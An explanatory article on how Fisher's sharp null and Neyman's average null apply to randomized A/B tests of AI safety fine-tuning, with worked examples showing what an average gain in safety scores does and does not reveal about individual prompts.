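# Fisher's and Neyman's null hypotheses in A/B tests of AI safety fine-tuning: what an average gain shows about individual prompts

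## What is compared when a safety fine-tune is tested?

An A/B test randomly assigns each case to one of two versions of something and compares the average results. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make this kind of comparison after retraining a model to behave more safely. They give difficult requests to the old and new models and publish the percentage of acceptable answers from each. A higher percentage for the new model is evidence that it is safer on average, but the two percentages do not show whether it is safer on any particular request.

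In a 1923 paper, Jerzy Neyman worked out how to estimate the average effect of a treatment over all the units in an experiment, and his method gives a test of the hypothesis that this average is zero. In his 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*, Ronald Fisher tested the stricter hypothesis that the treatment makes no difference to any unit. A drug that saves ten patients and kills ten others has an average effect of zero on survival, so it satisfies Neyman's hypothesis but not Fisher's. Ding wrote in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (2014) that the distinction has caused "lots of controversies and confusions" among statisticians.

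### The fine-tune, the prompt and the score

Fine-tuning is extra training that changes the behavior of a model that can already write fluent text. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes two common stages. The developer first trains the model on carefully chosen pairs of requests and good responses, and then on people's preferences between alternative responses to the same request. In a safety fine-tune, many of the requests are harmful or delicate. The *base model* is the model before the safety fine-tune, and the *tuned model* is the model after it. The base model is often a working chatbot that has already been through earlier rounds of safety training, like the default ChatGPT model that OpenAI updated in October 2025 to respond better to users in distress.

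A prompt is the text the model receives, which can be a question, an instruction, or a whole conversation up to the point where the model has to answer. Test prompts are not a sample of everyday use. OpenAI builds its main safety tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

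To respond to a prompt, a model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the response is complete. A *run* is one response sampled this way from one model. Because of the random draws, one run can be safe and another unsafe, even with the same model and prompt.

To get a safety score, a judge (often another language model) reads each response and decides whether it breaks the developer's rules. An acceptable response counts as 1 and an unacceptable one as 0, so the average is the proportion of safe responses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports these scores for the October update and for the August 15 version it replaced. The score rose from 0.805 to 0.890 on prompts about self-harm instructions, and from 0.273 to 0.926 on a new set about mental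 health emergencies. Scores rose in twelve of thirteen categories. The exception was extremism, where the score fell from 0.933 to 0.925, which may be due to chance. Each figure is an average over many prompts, so even a category that improved may contain prompts that got worse.

The score also depends on what the judge counts as safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) followed small open models through ordinary instruction training, which had no safety aim. One program checked their responses for harmful content, and another checked whether the model had complied or refused. For the smallest model, with about a billion parameters, harmful responses became rarer over five passes through the data while compliance rose overall. A developer would have reported a loss in safety if they measured it by refusals, but a gain if they measured it by harmful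 content. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a judge that favors long responses. Without unbiased human labels to correct it, judging more responses only makes the wrong estimate more precise. From here on, "safe" means safe according to the judge.

### Units and potential outcomes

The potential outcomes framework, which Neyman introduced and Donald Rubin popularized in the 1970s and 1980s, is the standard way to describe experiments of this sort. A *unit* is whatever receives a treatment, such as a patient, a plot of land, or a household. The course notes *The Neyman “potential outcomes” model for causal inference* represent each unit as a ticket with one number for each treatment it might get. Assigning the unit to a treatment reveals the number for that treatment and leaves the others hidden.

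The two treatments are the base model and the tuned model. For now, the unit is a prompt together with the one response it will get. Each unit's ticket has two numbers. Y(0) is the outcome if the base model answers, and Y(1) is the outcome if the tuned model answers. The *individual effect* is Y(1) − Y(0). Since outcomes are 0 or 1, the effect is +1 (unsafe under the base model, safe under the tuned one), −1 (the reverse) or 0.

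The table shows six invented prompts. The first three columns of numbers give facts about the prompts that nobody ever sees in full. The last two columns show one possible random assignment and what the tester learns from it.

| Prompt | Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect | Model assigned | Outcome seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | base | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | +1 | tuned | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | +1 | base | 0 |
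| 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | base | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | tuned | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | tuned | 1 |

The *average effect* is the mean of the individual effects over all N units in the test:

average effect = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)] = (mean of all Yᵢ(1)) − (mean of all Yᵢ(0))

For the six prompts, the average effect is (0 + 1 + 1 − 1 + 0 + 0)/6, or 1/6. The whole method depends on the second equality, which turns an average of differences into a difference of two averages. Each individual difference requires two outcomes from one unit, but a tester can estimate the two averages from separate groups of units. Other summaries, such as the median, lack this property. The median of the individual effects generally differs from the difference between the two medians, as an exercise in Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates.

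With outcomes of 0 and 1, the effect on a single prompt can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the average effect of 1/6 is not the effect on any of the six prompts. An average describes every prompt only if the effect is the same for all of them. The statistician Paul Holland made the general point in 1986: if effects vary a lot between units and we are interested in one particular unit, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it".

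### The fundamental problem, and what randomization does about it

Half of the table is hidden because nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect of the treatment on that unit. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. His example is a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic program or the standard one. At the end of the year the child has one test score, and the score the child would have had under the other program cannot be observed.

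Treating the same unit twice does not reveal both of its potential outcomes. Suppose a man has a headache and takes nothing, and the headache stays. The next time he takes aspirin, and it goes. *A First Course in Causal Inference* warns that the man before and the man after are two units with four potential outcomes between them, of which he has seen two. The second headache might have gone away by itself. To conclude that the aspirin worked, he has to assume that his untreated outcome was the same on both occasions, and he cannot test that assumption. Holland thought such assumptions of stability quite reasonable for some physical devices. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on has good grounds for saying what the switch did, provided the lamp was not already flickering. A language model is closer to the lamp than to a person, since a tester can put the same prompt to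 both models, but every run is random, so it is like a lamp that flickers.

Where stability assumptions cannot be made, Holland proposes estimating the average effect instead of the effect on a single unit. This works only if the units that get each treatment resemble the whole population, and they often do not. Frauen and colleagues describe a service that sends each user's query to one of several models and tends to send the hard queries to the largest. Comparing the logged results can make the largest model look worst only because it got the hardest queries.

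Random assignment removes this bias. Suppose the tester randomly assigns n of the N prompts to the tuned model and the rest to the base model. Each prompt has probability n/N of going to the tuned model, so the expected mean of the outcomes seen under that model is (1/n) × Σ (n/N) × Yᵢ(1) = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ(1). This is the mean of Y(1) over all the prompts, including those the tuned model never answered. By the same argument, the expected mean of the outcomes seen under the base model is the mean of Y(0) over all the prompts. The tester doesn't need to know which prompts are hard. As Ding stresses in his account of Neyman's framework, only the assignment is random, and the potential outcomes are fixed.

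A simulation in *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows how much the choice of whom to treat can distort a comparison. The treatment harms its 500 patients on average, with an effect of about −0.5. A doctor who knows each patient's individual effect treats only those the treatment will not harm. The treated patients then do better than the untreated ones by 2.17, so the treatment looks very beneficial. A doctor who doesn't know the individual effects and decides by coin flip gets a difference of −0.55, close to the true average effect.

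Randomization guarantees that the estimated effect equals the true average effect only on average over all possible assignments, so the estimate from a single test can differ from it. In the table above, two of the three prompts assigned to each model had safe outcomes, so the estimated effect is zero, while the true average effect is 1/6. There are 20 ways to assign three of the six prompts to each model. Across these assignments, the estimate ranges from −1/3 to 2/3, and its mean is exactly 1/6. With a thousand prompts in each group, the estimates vary far less, but they still vary, which is why testers need a significance test.

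### Two standard assumptions

Putting exactly two numbers on a ticket relies on two assumptions. Rubin spelled them out in 1980, and statisticians call the pair the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA.

One assumption is that each treatment has only one version. "Smoking" violates this assumption if the type of cigarette matters, because a person then has several possible outcomes under smoking. A model name can also cover several versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on that year's August updates, lists separate scores for three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. On prompts about violent illicit behavior, they are 0.913, 0.959 and 0.967. To define the treatment, a tester therefore has to fix the exact version of the model, its settings and any instructions it receives before the prompt.

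Fixing the version makes the comparison well defined, but it does not show that safety training caused the difference. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two pairs of models. The controlled pair had the same architecture and differed in training only in the approach to safety. One model learned to refuse, and the other learned to give whatever help it safely could. The other pair, the released products o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. Switching from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking has a well-defined effect on safety scores, but that effect combines all these differences. The results were similar in both pairs, which is reassuring in this case, but a developer with only a released pair would have had to guess whether safety training caused the difference.

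The remaining assumption, no interference, is that a unit's outcome does not depend on which treatment other units get. Vaccine trials violate it, since a person whose friends have had flu shots is less likely to catch the flu. Horta Ribeiro's Princeton lecture slides, *Potential Outcomes* (2026), apply the assumption to language models by requiring that the result of one run not depend on the treatment used for other problems or other runs. Starting a new conversation for every prompt mostly prevents interference, though both assumptions can still fail.

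### Three designs and a running example

Testers can assign prompts to models in three ways. In the *split design*, they randomly assign each prompt in a pool to either the base model or the tuned model. This is like a medical trial with prompts in place of patients, so the fundamental problem of causal inference applies in full.

In the *shared design*, both models answer every prompt. Developers' published scores for successive models generally come from fixed test sets used in this way. Neither model gets harder prompts, because both get the same ones, and for this reason Horta Ribeiro treats an ordinary benchmark as an experiment. In his example, each math problem is worded in two ways and run 30 times under each wording. He points out that the comparison is as fair as if a coin flip had assigned each run to a wording, because a run's number is an arbitrary label that doesn't affect the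 outcome.

The *live design* randomly assigns users to the base model or the tuned model and lets them write whatever they like. The units are now people with their own conversations, so no prompt need occur under both treatments. This design covers actual use, which test sets built from hard cases do not, and the results of the two can differ. In August 2026 OpenAI found that its new GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 0.901 on simulated conversations about self-harm, against 0.967 for the model it was to replace, a statistically significant drop. In what the company called online experimentation, it saw no increase in undesirable responses on that subject. It said it would investigate the disparity. Both results could be correct, because an average effect describes the units in the test, and adversarial simulations are very different from ordinary users.

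One invented example illustrates both the split and shared designs. Each model answers each of its prompts once. The base model responds safely to 90% of its prompts and the tuned model to 94%. A gain of this size is realistic, since GPT-5.5 Instant's score on violent illicit behavior rose from 0.913 to 0.959 with its May update.

| | Split design | Shared design |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 2,000, each answered by one model | 1,000, each answered by both models |
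| Safe outcomes, base model | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Safe outcomes, tuned model | 940 of 1,000 | 940 of 1,000 |
| Estimated average effect | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Both designs give the same percentages from the same number of runs, but the shared design also gives the tester a pair of outcomes for every prompt.

### The two null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is the claim of "no effect" that a significance test is meant to refute. The potential outcomes show that "no effect" can mean two things.

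Neyman's, the *average null*, is that the average effect is zero. The tuned model may be safer on some prompts and less safe on others, so long as the gains and losses cancel:

(1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)] = 0

Fisher's, the *sharp null*, is that the effect is zero for every unit. Prompts may differ from each other as much as they like, but changing the model changes no outcome:

Yᵢ(1) = Yᵢ(0) for every i = 1, …, N

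If the sharp null is true, so is the average null, since a list of zeros has a mean of zero. But the average null can also be true when the sharp null is false. Suppose that in one prompt a user asks for help with a burglary under the pretense of writing a novel. The base model helps and the tuned model declines, so Y(0) = 0, Y(1) = 1 and the effect is +1. In a second prompt, a user hints at suicide. The base model suggests where to find help, while the tuned model answers only the surface question, so Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0 and the effect is −1. Each model is safe on one of the two prompts, so the average effect is zero and the average null is true, even though the fine-tune changed both outcomes and made one of them worse.

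Some authors call the average null weak and the sharp null strong. Rubin's term "sharp" refers to how much the hypothesis specifies. The sharp null sets each ticket's hidden number equal to its visible one, so the tester can fill in the entire table, whereas the average null leaves the hidden numbers unknown. In the split design of the running example, 1,840 of the 2,000 prompts had a safe outcome. If the sharp null is true, those same 1,840 prompts would have had a safe outcome whichever model answered them, and the tuned model's lead of 40 comes only from which prompts it was randomly assigned.

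## What does rejecting the average null show?

In the split design of the running example, the tuned model was safe on 94% of its 1,000 prompts, and the base model was safe on 90% of a different 1,000. The fine-tune may have helped, or the tuned model may have happened to get easier prompts. Neyman worked out how large a gap the assignment alone tends to produce. If the observed gap is much larger than that, the tester rejects the average null and concludes that the average effect is not zero.

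### Fixed outcomes, random assignment

In his 1923 paper on comparing crop varieties, published in English as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990), Neyman imagined an urn for each variety. Each urn holds one ball for every plot in the field, labeled with the yield that variety would have on that plot. When the experimenter draws a ball from one urn, the balls for the same plot disappear from the other urns, because a plot can grow only one variety at a time. The labels are fixed, so only the draw is random.

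The split design can be modeled as two urns, each with 2,000 balls, one per prompt. The balls in the tuned model's urn are labeled with the values of Y(1), and those in the base model's urn with the values of Y(0). The tester draws 1,000 balls from the tuned model's urn, and each draw removes the same prompt's ball from the base model's urn. The tester then subtracts the mean of the 1,000 balls left in the base model's urn from the mean of the 1,000 drawn. As the previous section showed, the mean of this difference over all possible assignments is exactly the average effect, so the estimate is unbiased.

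Any single estimate will usually miss. When the two groups are the same size, a formula in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) reduces the miss to something simple. Give each prompt a total, Y(0) + Y(1), which is 2 if both models are safe on it, 1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. Then

estimate − average effect = (1/N) × (sum of totals in the tuned group − sum of totals in the base group)

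In the previous section's table of six prompts, the tuned model's prompts have totals of 1, 0 and 2, and the base model's have 2, 1 and 1. The tuned model had slightly harder prompts, so the miss is (3 − 4)/6, or −1/6, and the estimate came out as zero when the average effect was 1/6.

### The variance and the term nobody can estimate

Neyman's formula for the variance of the estimate, meaning its average squared miss over all possible assignments, is in modern notation

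variance = S₁²/N₁ + S₀²/N₀ − Sτ²/N

Here N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of prompts that go to the tuned and base models, and N is their sum. S₁² is the variance of Y(1) over all N prompts, S₀² is the variance of Y(0), and Sτ² is the variance of the individual effects:

Sτ² = Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) − average effect]² / (N − 1)

The minus sign means, surprisingly, that for given values of S₁² and S₀², the estimate has lower variance when the effects vary more from prompt to prompt.

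The burglary prompt and the suicide prompt from the previous section show how this can happen. Suppose a coin flip decides which model gets which prompt. If the tuned model gets the burglary prompt, both responses are safe. If it gets the suicide prompt, both are unsafe. The difference is zero either way, which equals the average effect. Now replace the pair with one prompt on which both models are safe and one on which neither is. Each model would still be safe on one prompt out of two, so the average effect is still zero. But the estimate is now +1 or −1, depending on the coin flip. Its variance rises from 0 to 1 because Sτ² falls from 2 to 0.

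A tester can estimate S₁² and S₀² from the outcomes in the two groups. To estimate Sτ², they would need to know how Y(0) and Y(1) go together on the same prompt, and the split design never shows both. Neyman put the difficulty in terms of r, the correlation between the yields of two varieties on the same plot. Since he had no direct way to calculate r, he concluded that it was "necessary to take r = 1". If the two varieties' yields are equally spread out, this amounts to assuming that the effect is the same on every plot, which makes Sτ² zero. The usual practice today is to drop the term:

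estimated variance = s₁²/N₁ + s₀²/N₀

where s₁² and s₀² are the variances of the outcomes seen in each group. The square root of this is the usual standard error.

Sτ² cannot be negative, so not subtracting it can only raise the estimated variance. Averaged over all assignments, the estimate is too large, or exactly right if every unit has the same effect, as Ding points out. Statisticians call such a standard error conservative, although a single test can still underestimate the variance by chance.

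The assumption of a constant effect is almost never exactly right when each outcome is either safe or unsafe. Ding and Dasgupta (2015), in *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments*, note that a constant effect allows only three cases: no outcome changes, every prompt goes from unsafe to safe, or every prompt goes from safe to unsafe. An average effect of four points therefore rules out a constant effect.

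Neyman conjectured that standard errors that were too large, and therefore too cautious, had often led researchers to dismiss real differences between varieties as random fluctuation.

### The running example

For outcomes of 0 and 1, the variance within a group depends only on the proportion of safe outcomes, so the standard error is

√(0.94 × 0.06/999 + 0.90 × 0.10/999) ≈ 0.0121

or about 1.2 percentage points. The test statistic z is the estimate divided by its standard error, 0.04/0.0121, or about 3.3. In an experiment this large, the possible estimates follow a bell curve closely. If the average effect were zero, a z at least this far from zero would turn up in about one test in a thousand, or fewer. The customary threshold is one in twenty, which corresponds to a z of 1.96, so the tester rejects the average null.

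The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.6 to 6.4 points. In large experiments, an interval computed this way contains the average effect for at least 95% of the possible assignments.

The tester can narrow the interval slightly. Sτ² is unknown, but Ding and Dasgupta prove that with 0/1 outcomes it cannot fall below a minimum that depends on the average effect. Subtracting that minimum reduces the standard error from 1.21 to 1.13 points and narrows the interval to about 1.8 to 6.2. *Sharp bounds on the variance in randomized experiments* (2014) provides an upper bound on the variance that gives the narrowest conservative intervals of this type in large experiments. All of these intervals are still for the average effect.

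### Three populations with the same average

With 0/1 outcomes, each improved prompt adds 1 to the sum of effects and each worsened prompt subtracts 1. Hence

average effect = (number improved − number worsened)/N

The estimate of four points therefore corresponds to a net gain of 80 prompts out of 2,000, and the interval to a net gain of roughly 33 to 127. Rejecting the average null in this direction is good evidence that more prompts improved than worsened, but it does not show how many did each. The table gives three invented populations of 2,000 prompts that the running example could have come from.

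| | None worsened | A few worsened | Many worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe under both models | 1,800 | 1,780 | 1,700 |
| Improved | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Worsened | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Unsafe under both models | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Average effect | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Expected safe outcomes, base group | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Expected safe outcomes, tuned group | 940 of 1,000 | 940 of 1,000 | 940 of 1,000 |
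| True standard error, in points | 1.13 | 1.08 | 0.88 |

These outcomes are very different for a developer. The fine-tune did no damage in the left-hand population, but in the right-hand one the tuned model responds unsafely to one in eighteen of the prompts that the base model would have handled safely. Yet the expected result of the test is the same for all three populations. Only the true standard errors differ, and the tester cannot observe them because a test uses one assignment and produces one estimate. The usual formula for the standard error gives about 1.21 points for each population.

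A bigger test does not solve this. With ten times as many prompts and the same percentages, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points and the interval narrows to 3.25 to 4.75. But multiplying every count in the table by ten leaves the three populations with the same average effect, so the narrower interval fits each equally well. This is because the four counts (safe under both, improved, worsened, unsafe under both) must add up to N, which leaves three free to vary, while the test estimates only two quantities, the proportion safe under each model. Even if the tester knew both proportions exactly, one count would remain undetermined, within limits that a later section derives from the proportions.

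This covers only how many prompts had a different outcome after fine-tuning. To find out which ones did, the tester would need both outcomes for individual prompts, which the split design cannot provide.

A small p-value doesn't help here either, because it depends on both the size of the effect and the number of prompts tested. Horta Ribeiro warns that a large enough sample makes even a tiny effect statistically significant. With about 430,000 prompts per model, a rise from 94.0% to 94.1% would be enough to reject the average null.

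### When the test does not reject

Suppose the developer had used only 100 prompts per model and seen the same percentages, 90 safe outcomes against 94. The standard error would be about 3.8 points and z about 1.0, so the tester would not reject the average null. The interval would run from about −3.5 to 11.5 points. Reporting that the fine-tune had no effect on safety would be a mistake, because the data would be compatible with both a moderate loss and a gain much larger than four points. Horta Ribeiro lists "no effect" among the common misreadings of a p-value above 0.05. The interval is more useful than the decision not to reject, because it shows which average effects the data make implausible.

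If a large test gives a narrow interval around zero, we can conclude that the average effect is small, but not that the fine-tune changed little. For example, a fine-tune could make responses safe on 180 of 2,000 prompts and unsafe on another 180, with both models safe on 90% overall. The average null would be true, so a test of any size should fail to reject it, even though the fine-tune changed the outcome on 18% of the prompts.

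The usual standard error formula is also conservative in this case. With that many prompts moving in opposite directions, it gives 1.34 points, while the true standard error is 0.95. A test that should wrongly reject a true null one time in twenty would therefore do so only about one time in 180. This overestimate makes a real average effect harder to detect when individual effects vary a lot.

### The tested prompts and a wider population

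So far, the average effect has been the average over the 2,000 prompts in the test. Even for those prompts, it is uncertain because half of the potential outcomes are missing. But a developer usually wants to draw a conclusion about prompts outside the test. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. According to the report, two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the universe.

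Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, suggests targeting the fixed set when reporting a score on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, and the population when the problems stand in for a wider class of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, takes the population view and treats the questions as random draws from an infinite, unobserved pool. For two models that answer separate sets of questions, his formula gives a standard error of 1.2 points in the running example, the same as Neyman's.

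The two views agree because sampling adds a source of error. A random sample of prompts will by chance contain too many or too few improved ones, so its average effect differs from the population's. This adds, on average, Sτ²/N to the variance, the same amount that Neyman's formula subtracts. Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan (2024), in *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments*, conclude that the usual interval is conservative for the tested units and has the right coverage for the population in large samples. They also warn that tightened standard errors are generally too small for the population. The figure of 1.13 points is therefore valid only for the 2,000 tested prompts.

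This agreement depends on running each prompt once. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. They calculated the interval obtained by treating a model's 495 runs as independent. For a typical model, it was about twice as wide as it should be for those 99 problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so its score on the same problems would hardly change in a repeat, but the extra runs gave little information about other problems.

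The population interval assumes that the prompts were sampled at random from the population. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) query a model on some of a benchmark's questions to estimate its accuracy on all of them, so their population is a real list. More often there is no such list. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems available, and they acknowledge that treating these as a random draw from a population is an idealization. Safety prompts are further from a random draw, since developers such as OpenAI deliberately collect cases that their models handle badly.

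If effects vary between kinds of prompt, the mix of prompts can reverse the sign of the average effect. Suppose the fine-tune raises the proportion of safe responses by 10 points on openly harmful requests and lowers it by 2 points on ambiguous ones. A test with equal numbers of each shows an average gain of 4 points. If users send 5% openly harmful requests and 95% ambiguous ones, the same fine-tune lowers the overall proportion of safe responses by 1.4 points. The interval of 1.6 to 6.4 points accounts for chance in the assignment or in random sampling, but not for the developer's choice of mix.

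## What does rejecting the sharp null show?

Unlike Neyman's test, Fisher's test doesn't need an estimated standard error, which is usually too large, or enough prompts for the bell curve to be a good approximation. The sharp null specifies every hidden outcome, so the tester can work out exactly what any other random assignment would have produced. If the actual result is very unusual among these results, the tester rejects the sharp null and concludes that the fine-tune changed the outcome on at least one prompt. The same test often supports the stronger conclusion that the outcome improved on at least one prompt, but it does not identify which one.

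### Fisher's randomization test

Fisher's example, reprinted in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), is a woman who says she can tell by taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She tastes eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and picks the four she thinks had the milk first. If she has no such ability, she would have picked the same four cups whichever ones had the milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so she would then have a 1 in 70 chance of getting all four right.

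For the split design, the test has four steps:

1. Assume the sharp null, Y(1) = Y(0) for every prompt.
2. Fill in each prompt's hidden outcome with the outcome seen for that prompt.
3. For every assignment that the randomization could have produced, compute the difference between the two groups' proportions of safe outcomes.
4. Find the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the actual one. This share is the p-value.

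Suppose a tester has ten prompts and randomly assigns five to each model. The tuned model is safe on all five of its prompts and the base model on one of its five, so the difference in safety rates is 0.8. The table below uses the sharp null to fill in each prompt's outcome under the model it wasn't assigned to.

| Prompts | Model assigned | Y(0) | Y(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | tuned | hidden, filled in as 1 | 1 |
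| 6 | base | 1 | hidden, filled in as 1 |
| 7 to 10 | base | 0 | hidden, filled in as 0 |

Under the sharp null, prompts 1 to 6 are safe with either model and prompts 7 to 10 are unsafe with either. There are 252 ways to choose the five prompts for the tuned model, and they give only five different results.

| Safe in tuned group | Safe in base group | Difference | Number of assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
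| 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 60 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 120 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.4 | 60 |
| 1 | 5 | −0.8 | 6 |

The tuned group has five safe outcomes only if all its prompts come from the six safe ones. This can happen in six ways, one for each safe prompt left out. The one-sided p-value, which counts only differences in the tuned model's favor, is 6/252, or about 0.024. The two-sided p-value also counts the six assignments with a difference of −0.8, so it is 12/252, or about 0.048. Both are below the customary 0.05, so the tester rejects the sharp null.

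The running example has 2,000 prompts and more than 10^600 possible assignments, too many to check one by one. Ding describes the usual solution: draw a large number of assignments at random and compute the share from those. With 0/1 outcomes, the hypergeometric distribution gives the exact share. This calculation is called Fisher's exact test. The one-sided p-value for the running example is about 0.0006.

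Ding and Dasgupta show that, for 0/1 outcomes, measuring the gap between the groups in some other way, such as a ratio, would make no difference to the test. Under the sharp null, the total number of safe outcomes is the same for every assignment, so the number in the tuned group determines the number in the control group, and therefore the value of any statistic that compares the two.

The randomization justifies the calculation. People also apply Fisher's exact test to data that nobody randomized, which Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, call a quasi-randomization test. The arithmetic is the same, but the justification has to come from assumptions about how the data arose.

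### What follows for the ten prompts

Rubin called Fisher's procedure a "stochastic proof by contradiction". An ordinary proof by contradiction shows that an assumption leads to something impossible. Here, the sharp null leads to a result that would occur in only one of 42 assignments. So either an unlikely assignment came up, or the outcome on at least one prompt depends on which model answers it.

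The test does not show which prompt that is. Each of the ten hidden outcomes could be 0 or 1, so 1,024 tables are consistent with what the tester saw. The tuned model was safe on prompts 1 to 5 and the base model was unsafe on prompts 7 to 10, so each of these nine prompts either improved or stayed the same. The base model might also have been safe on prompt 1, so a developer who presents that prompt as a success could be wrong.

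The test also doesn't rule out that fine-tuning made some responses worse. The base model was safe on prompt 6, and the tuned model wasn't tested on it. If the tuned model would have been unsafe on that prompt, fine-tuning made the response worse, but the test results would be the same.

The p-value does not show how many prompts changed either. Rejecting the sharp null rules out only the answer "none".

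For this reason, many statisticians have considered the sharp null hardly worth testing. Neyman called it "uninteresting and academic" in 1935. The objection is somewhat reasonable here, since few people would expect a retrained model to produce the same outcome as its predecessor on every one of 2,000 difficult prompts.

### The bounded null

A one-sided test that rejects the sharp null also rejects the bounded null, which says that no prompt improved but allows any number to have worsened. Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021) prove in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* that the one-sided p-value is valid for this hypothesis too, meaning that if the bounded null is true, a p-value of 0.05 or less comes up in at most 5% of assignments.

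If a fine-tune changes nothing, the sharp null is true, and the test wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. If the fine-tune instead changes one prompt's outcome from safe to unsafe, the data differ only when that prompt is in the tuned group. That group then has one fewer safe outcome, and with five prompts per group the observed difference falls by 0.2.

The filled-in table also changes, because the tester now enters that prompt as unsafe under both models. The difference falls by 0.2 for every assignment that puts the prompt in the tuned group, including the actual one, and rises by 0.2 for every assignment that puts it in the base group. Any assignment that gave a difference at least as large as the actual one therefore still does, and others may now do so too, so the p-value can only stay the same or rise. For instance, if one of the five safe outcomes in the tuned group had been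 unsafe, the p-value would have been 26/252, or about 0.10.

Worsened prompts therefore make a false rejection less likely. With a p-value of 0.024, the tester can reject the hypothesis that no prompt improved, provided they chose the direction of the test before seeing the results. The theorem also covers graded scores, groups of unequal size and more complicated random assignment. It requires a suitable statistic, such as the difference in means or any of the common rank-based statistics.

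### When the test also covers the average

Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) prove in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* that, with 0/1 outcomes and groups of equal size, the one-sided p-value is also valid for the hypothesis that the average effect is zero or negative. The 0.024 is therefore evidence that more of the ten prompts improved than worsened. This p-value is valid without approximation, whereas Neyman's test would need a bell-curve approximation, for which ten prompts are too few.

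This is because a prompt that is safe under only one model, like the burglary and suicide prompts, adds no chance variation from the random assignment. Fisher's test treats every prompt as safe under both models or under neither, so it allows for at least as much chance variation as there really is.

Suppose that prompt 1 improved, prompt 6 worsened and nothing else changed. The average effect is then zero, and a difference of 0.8 or more would occur in only 2 of the 252 assignments. The calculation under Fisher's sharp null gives 6, so his test is conservative in this case.

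Sudijono and colleagues show that doubling the one-sided p-value keeps it valid when the groups are unequal. The result fails for graded scores, and they give an example in which Fisher's test rejects a true average null too often.

### How large is the largest effect?

Suppose the judge gives each response a safety score from 0 to 10 instead of a pass or fail. The tuned model answers three prompts and scores 9, 8 and 7, and the base model answers three others and scores 4, 3 and 2. The tester can then ask how much tuning raised the score on the prompt it improved most.

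To test the hypothesis that the fine-tune added exactly c points to every prompt's score, the tester subtracts c from each of the tuned model's scores. If the hypothesis is true, the results are the scores the base model would have received on those prompts, and any remaining gap between the groups is due to chance. The tester then runs Fisher's test on the adjusted scores, using the 20 possible assignments.

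| Points subtracted | Adjusted tuned scores | Base scores | Assignments with as large a difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9, 8, 7 | 4, 3, 2 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 7, 6, 5 | 4, 3, 2 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 6, 5, 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 5, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 5 | 0.25 |

A tester who rejects at p-values of 0.10 or less rejects every c below 4. The remaining values, 4 and above, form a 90% confidence interval. Statisticians call this procedure inverting the test. They traditionally interpret the interval as containing the effect, assuming that the effect is the same for every unit. That assumption is rarely believable.

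Caughey and colleagues remove this assumption. By the same argument as for the bounded null, a one-sided test that rejects "every effect is exactly c" also rejects "every effect is at most c". The interval is therefore valid for the largest individual effect, however much the effects vary. In this example, the tester can be 90% confident that at least one prompt gained 4 points or more. The interval gives no upper limit and does not show which prompt gained the most. With pass/fail outcomes it would add nothing, because the largest effect is 1 if any prompt improved.

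### How many prompts improved?

The same approach can give a minimum number of improved prompts. To test the claim that at most two of the original ten prompts improved, the tester goes through the 92 possible tables in which this is true and works out, for each, how often a random assignment would produce a difference of 0.8 or more. The highest proportion for any of these tables is 11 of the 252 assignments, or 0.044, so the tester can reject the claim at the 0.05 level. For the claim that at most three improved, the highest proportion is 18 of the 252, or 0.071, so the tester cannot reject it. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that at least three of the ten prompts improved. But any of nine prompts could be among those that improved, and the test does not show which.

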